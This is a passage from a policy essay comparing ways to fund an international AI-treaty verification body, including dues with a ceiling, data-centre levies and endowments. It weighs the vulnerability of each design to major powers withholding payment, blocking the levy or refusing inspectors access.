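An inspectorate could not work this way, because no UN office has 500 inspectors to lend. Forty experts need only a small borrowed staff to write a yearly report. Company donations would also be much more dangerous for an inspectorate, which might have to report that a donor had broken the rules. A donor to a scientific panel might only hope to influence what it writes about AI in general.

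### Four ways to raise $300 million a year

The next table compares four designs, again with illustrative figures. The first three start with a reserve of $150 million, or half a year's budget. "Cover" is how long that reserve could fill the gap if the body kept spending $300 million a year.

- Under UN-style dues, the two largest payers owe 22% and 20%.
- Under the ceiling, no member owes more than 10%, and the body can bill the remaining members up to 10% extra to replace missing dues.
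- The levy is a charge on computing that data centres pay directly to the body. The two largest host countries account for 60% and 20% of the income, a guess meant to reflect how concentrated AI computing is.
- The endowment of $7.5 billion is already paid in, and the body spends 4% of it a year.

| Design | Income after one major state stops | Cover | Income after two stop | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
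| UN-style dues | $234 million | 27 months | $174 million | 14 months |
| 10% ceiling with extra bills | $297 million | 50 years | $264 million | 50 months |
| Levy on data centres | $120 million | 10 months | $60 million | 7.5 months |
| Endowment | $300 million | No gap to fill | $300 million | No gap to fill |

UN-style dues look better here than they do at the UN because the reserve is larger. If the reserve held only two months of spending, about what the UN's holds when full, the body could cover one major payer's missing dues for nine months, or both major payers' for less than five.

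Under the ceiling, if one member withholds its $30 million, the others still owe $270 million. They pay 10% extra, or $27 million, so the body is short by only $3 million a year. If two members withhold, the others owe $240 million and pay $24 million extra, which leaves a gap of $36 million. Parliaments might refuse to pay the extra, in which case the reserve would last 60 months with one member missing and 30 months with two, still about twice as long as under UN-style dues.

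The levy on companies does worst because the world's AI computing is more concentrated than its national income. This gives the largest host country more power over the budget than the UN scale gives the largest payer. In an ordinary year, though, companies are probably more reliable than governments, since they don't need a parliament to approve each payment and can't use it to bargain in budget talks.

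An endowment is the only design in which later refusals to pay make no difference, but states must first pay into it. If members contributed according to the UN scale and the United States and China never sent their 42%, the fund would reach only $4.35 billion. That would yield $174 million a year, the same amount UN-style dues would bring in if both countries stopped paying. Even a fully funded endowment would lose income in a market crash.

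The endowment requires 50 times as much money at the start as the reserve in the other designs. Collecting that money could take many years, and by then developers might have built the systems that the agreement was meant to control.

### Where a government could stop a levy

The rate could be very low, since a 0.1% charge on $300 billion of spending would raise the full $300 million. Curl reported in 2024 that large technology companies planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres. Deciding where to collect the charge is harder than setting the rate.

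According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. Billing so few companies would take little administration, but one government could stop most of the income.

| Who pays the levy | Who could stop most of it | Share lost (illustrative) | Income left | Cover from $150 million |
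|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The United States | 80% | $60 million | 7.5 months |
| Chip factory | Taiwan's authorities | 90% | $30 million | 6.7 months |
| Chip buyer | The government where most buyers are based | 70% | $90 million | 8.6 months |
| Data centre operator | The largest host country | 60% | $120 million | 10 months |

A government could tell its companies not to pay, or end their duty to pay by leaving the treaty. It could also collect the money and keep it, so the body should bill companies directly, as the oil pollution funds do.

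Taiwan is a special case because it is not a UN member and China claims it as Chinese territory. It still accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the IAEA and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. This arrangement could include a levy, though both the United States and China would have to tolerate it.

Another option is to charge a company further up the supply chain, ASML, the Dutch firm that is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Dutch government might be willing to help, since it published the September call for an oversight body. But the machines ASML has already sold would keep producing chips without raising any money.

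Collecting from data centres spreads the risk most widely. It also produces a steadier income than a charge on new chips, especially if the agreement works. The draft treaty would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. If it did, a charge on sales would bring in less, but inspectors would still have to monitor all the chips already in use.

As with any charge on declared activity, the main drawback is that owners could save money by declaring less. The draft treaty's technical body could partly solve this problem by making its approval conditional on payment, because every transfer of AI chips and every medium-sized training run would need that approval. A company that wants to use its chips legally would then have a reason to pay. The fee should be the same whether the body approves or refuses a request, so that the body has no financial reason to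 approve more requests.

### Currencies, banks, hosts and borrowed staff

A body with enough income on paper can still run short of money when exchange rates change. If it billed members in dollars but paid 60% of its costs in euros, a 10% rise in the euro against the dollar would add $18 million to those costs, more than half of what a member at the 10% ceiling would owe. The simplest protection is to bill members in the currencies the body spends.

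Bank accounts are a more serious weakness. Banks settle most international dollar payments through the United States, so American sanctions could interrupt the payroll of an organisation based elsewhere. Paying staff three months in advance, as the International Criminal Court reportedly did, would require about $44 million under the illustrative budget. The body could keep that sum in another currency, preferably at a central bank because commercial banks fear losing access to the dollar.

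The host country also has influence because it issues visas to staff and decides how quickly equipment clears customs. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China proposed it, and the other founders include Russia, Brazil and ten African countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the body as an independent organisation for cooperation and governance, and does not mention inspections.

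If the Shanghai organisation ever took on verification, its host, China, would be one of the two countries that inspectors most needed to watch. Headquarters in New York or Washington would have the same problem. A country with little AI computing would be a better host. Vienna, which already hosts the nuclear and test ban inspectorates, is one option. A second office on another continent could take over some of the work if the first host became obstructive.

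Lent staff and equipment save the body money, but the lending state can take them back overnight. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would supply the auditors placed inside high-risk organisations. If each lent 100 of the body's 500 inspectors and one recalled its share, the body would lose a fifth of its inspectors with no change in income. No financial reserve could replace trained inspectors within a month. Borrowed staff may also work for their own countries' intelligence services, as happened during the Iraq inspections.

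China and the United States would not trust each other's sensors in their data centres, so the body should own its equipment and let both sides examine the design. It should also keep spares, because mass-producing monitoring equipment could take months to years, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

### What money cannot do without access

A government that hosts much of the world's AI computing can keep inspectors out, however well funded they are. If it hosts 60% of the computing and refuses access, a fully funded body can inspect at most the other 40%. Under UN-style dues, a body that lost its two largest payers would still have 58% of its budget. If it could enter every data centre, it would probably find out more than the fully funded body.

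States can also refuse access with little consequence, as Russia did under New START. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that the states of greatest concern can decline the IAEA's most intrusive inspections, because the agreement that allows those inspections is voluntary. The draft AI treaty has a similar gap. It requires the consensus of the Executive Council to inspect a suspected secret site, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of themselves.

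On this view, diplomats who spend months on dues and reserves are working on the wrong problem. Whether the major powers pay for verification depends on whether they want it, and a well-designed budget will not make them want it.

Governments often have mixed motives. A state may want the benefits of an agreement, and the good reputation that comes with it, while hoping that the inspectors never look too closely. If it can weaken them by paying late, it never has to choose openly between the agreement and avoiding scrutiny. Secure funding removes that option. When inspectors are short of money, outsiders can't easily tell whether a missed visit was due to that or to a refusal. If the inspectors have the money, staff and equipment to visit a data centre and still don't go in, everyone can see that the government refused.

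Secure funding also lets inspections continue in other countries if one large power refuses them. A country that accepts limits on its own AI industry will still want to know that its neighbours are doing the same. Satellites and records of electricity use can still locate the largest data centres in the country that refused. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 advanced chips. But these methods would not show what the chips were doing.

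Whether an AI agreement could work if some countries refused full inspections depends on its purpose. The nuclear system has worked for decades even though the five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited inspections, because its main purpose is to stop other countries from building bombs. An AI agreement with a similar aim could also survive some refusals. An agreement to restrain the most advanced developers probably could not, because the country that refused might have the most advanced AI, and the other members would then have little reason to hold back their own companies.

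Visibility helps only if other states respond. Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to states outside it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also ties chip imports to accepting oversight. This threat would work well against a country that buys its chips abroad, but less well against the United States, which designs most of them. American companies still need Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, though Taiwan and the Netherlands would take a large risk by using that dependence against Washington.

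### A possible combination

Of the options compared, ordinary dues with a low ceiling on each member's share look best as the main source of income. For a $300 million budget, the United States and China would each owe $30 million a year. The other members would owe $240 million together, which is $66 million more than under the UN scale. France's bill, for example, would rise from about $12 million to about $16 million. Members would pay each year's dues before the year began, and the first year's before the body opened. If a member didn't pay, the body could bill the others up to 10% extra to replace the missing dues, and would treat the extra money as a loan.

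A levy on data centres would then build up the reserve instead of paying for inspections. At $50 million a year, it would fill a $150 million reserve in three years. The levy's weakness would matter much less in this role, because if the country with 60% of the computing refused to take part, the reserve would take seven and a half years to fill but no inspectors would lose their jobs. The body would be vulnerable until the reserve was full, so the founding members should pay in at least $50 million at the start.

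Members would adopt the budget by a two-thirds majority. If they failed to agree, the previous budget would continue, adjusted for inflation. All inspectors would be employees of the body.

Voluntary contributions could pay for research and training but not for choosing or inspecting sites. Curl recommends that an AI organisation be able to do its core work even if every donor withdrew. He also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas to cap any one donor's share of a programme and require a minimum number of donors.

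The treaty should also deal with states that refuse to admit inspectors. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's decision. A stronger rule would require the head of the organisation to publish every refusal once that deadline passes, without asking members for permission. The head could also publish a monthly list of unpaid dues and of any inspections the body had cancelled for lack of money.

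This plan's greatest weakness is that the two most important countries may reject it. Each would pay a tenth of the dues and have no veto over the budget of an organisation that could accuse it of breaking a treaty. They might insist on something closer to the American draft, with a two-member council and decisions by consensus. Members could offer them permanent seats on the governing board in exchange for majority voting on the budget, but they might still refuse.

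The ceiling also assumes that large payers act separately. If a major power persuaded its allies to stop paying too, and together they owed 40% of the dues, the other members would still owe $180 million and could pay $18 million extra. The body would be $102 million short each year, and a full reserve would last less than 18 months, only slightly longer than under UN-style dues if the United States and China both stopped paying.

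Costs could rise faster than members are willing to pay. If the body had to monitor 300 data centres instead of 100 and its budget doubled, the same $150 million reserve would equal only a quarter of a year's budget and would cover a shortfall for half as long. Members would have to approve a larger reserve while doubling their dues. If the budget stayed flat, as the IAEA's has for years, the body would have too few inspectors even if every member paid on time.
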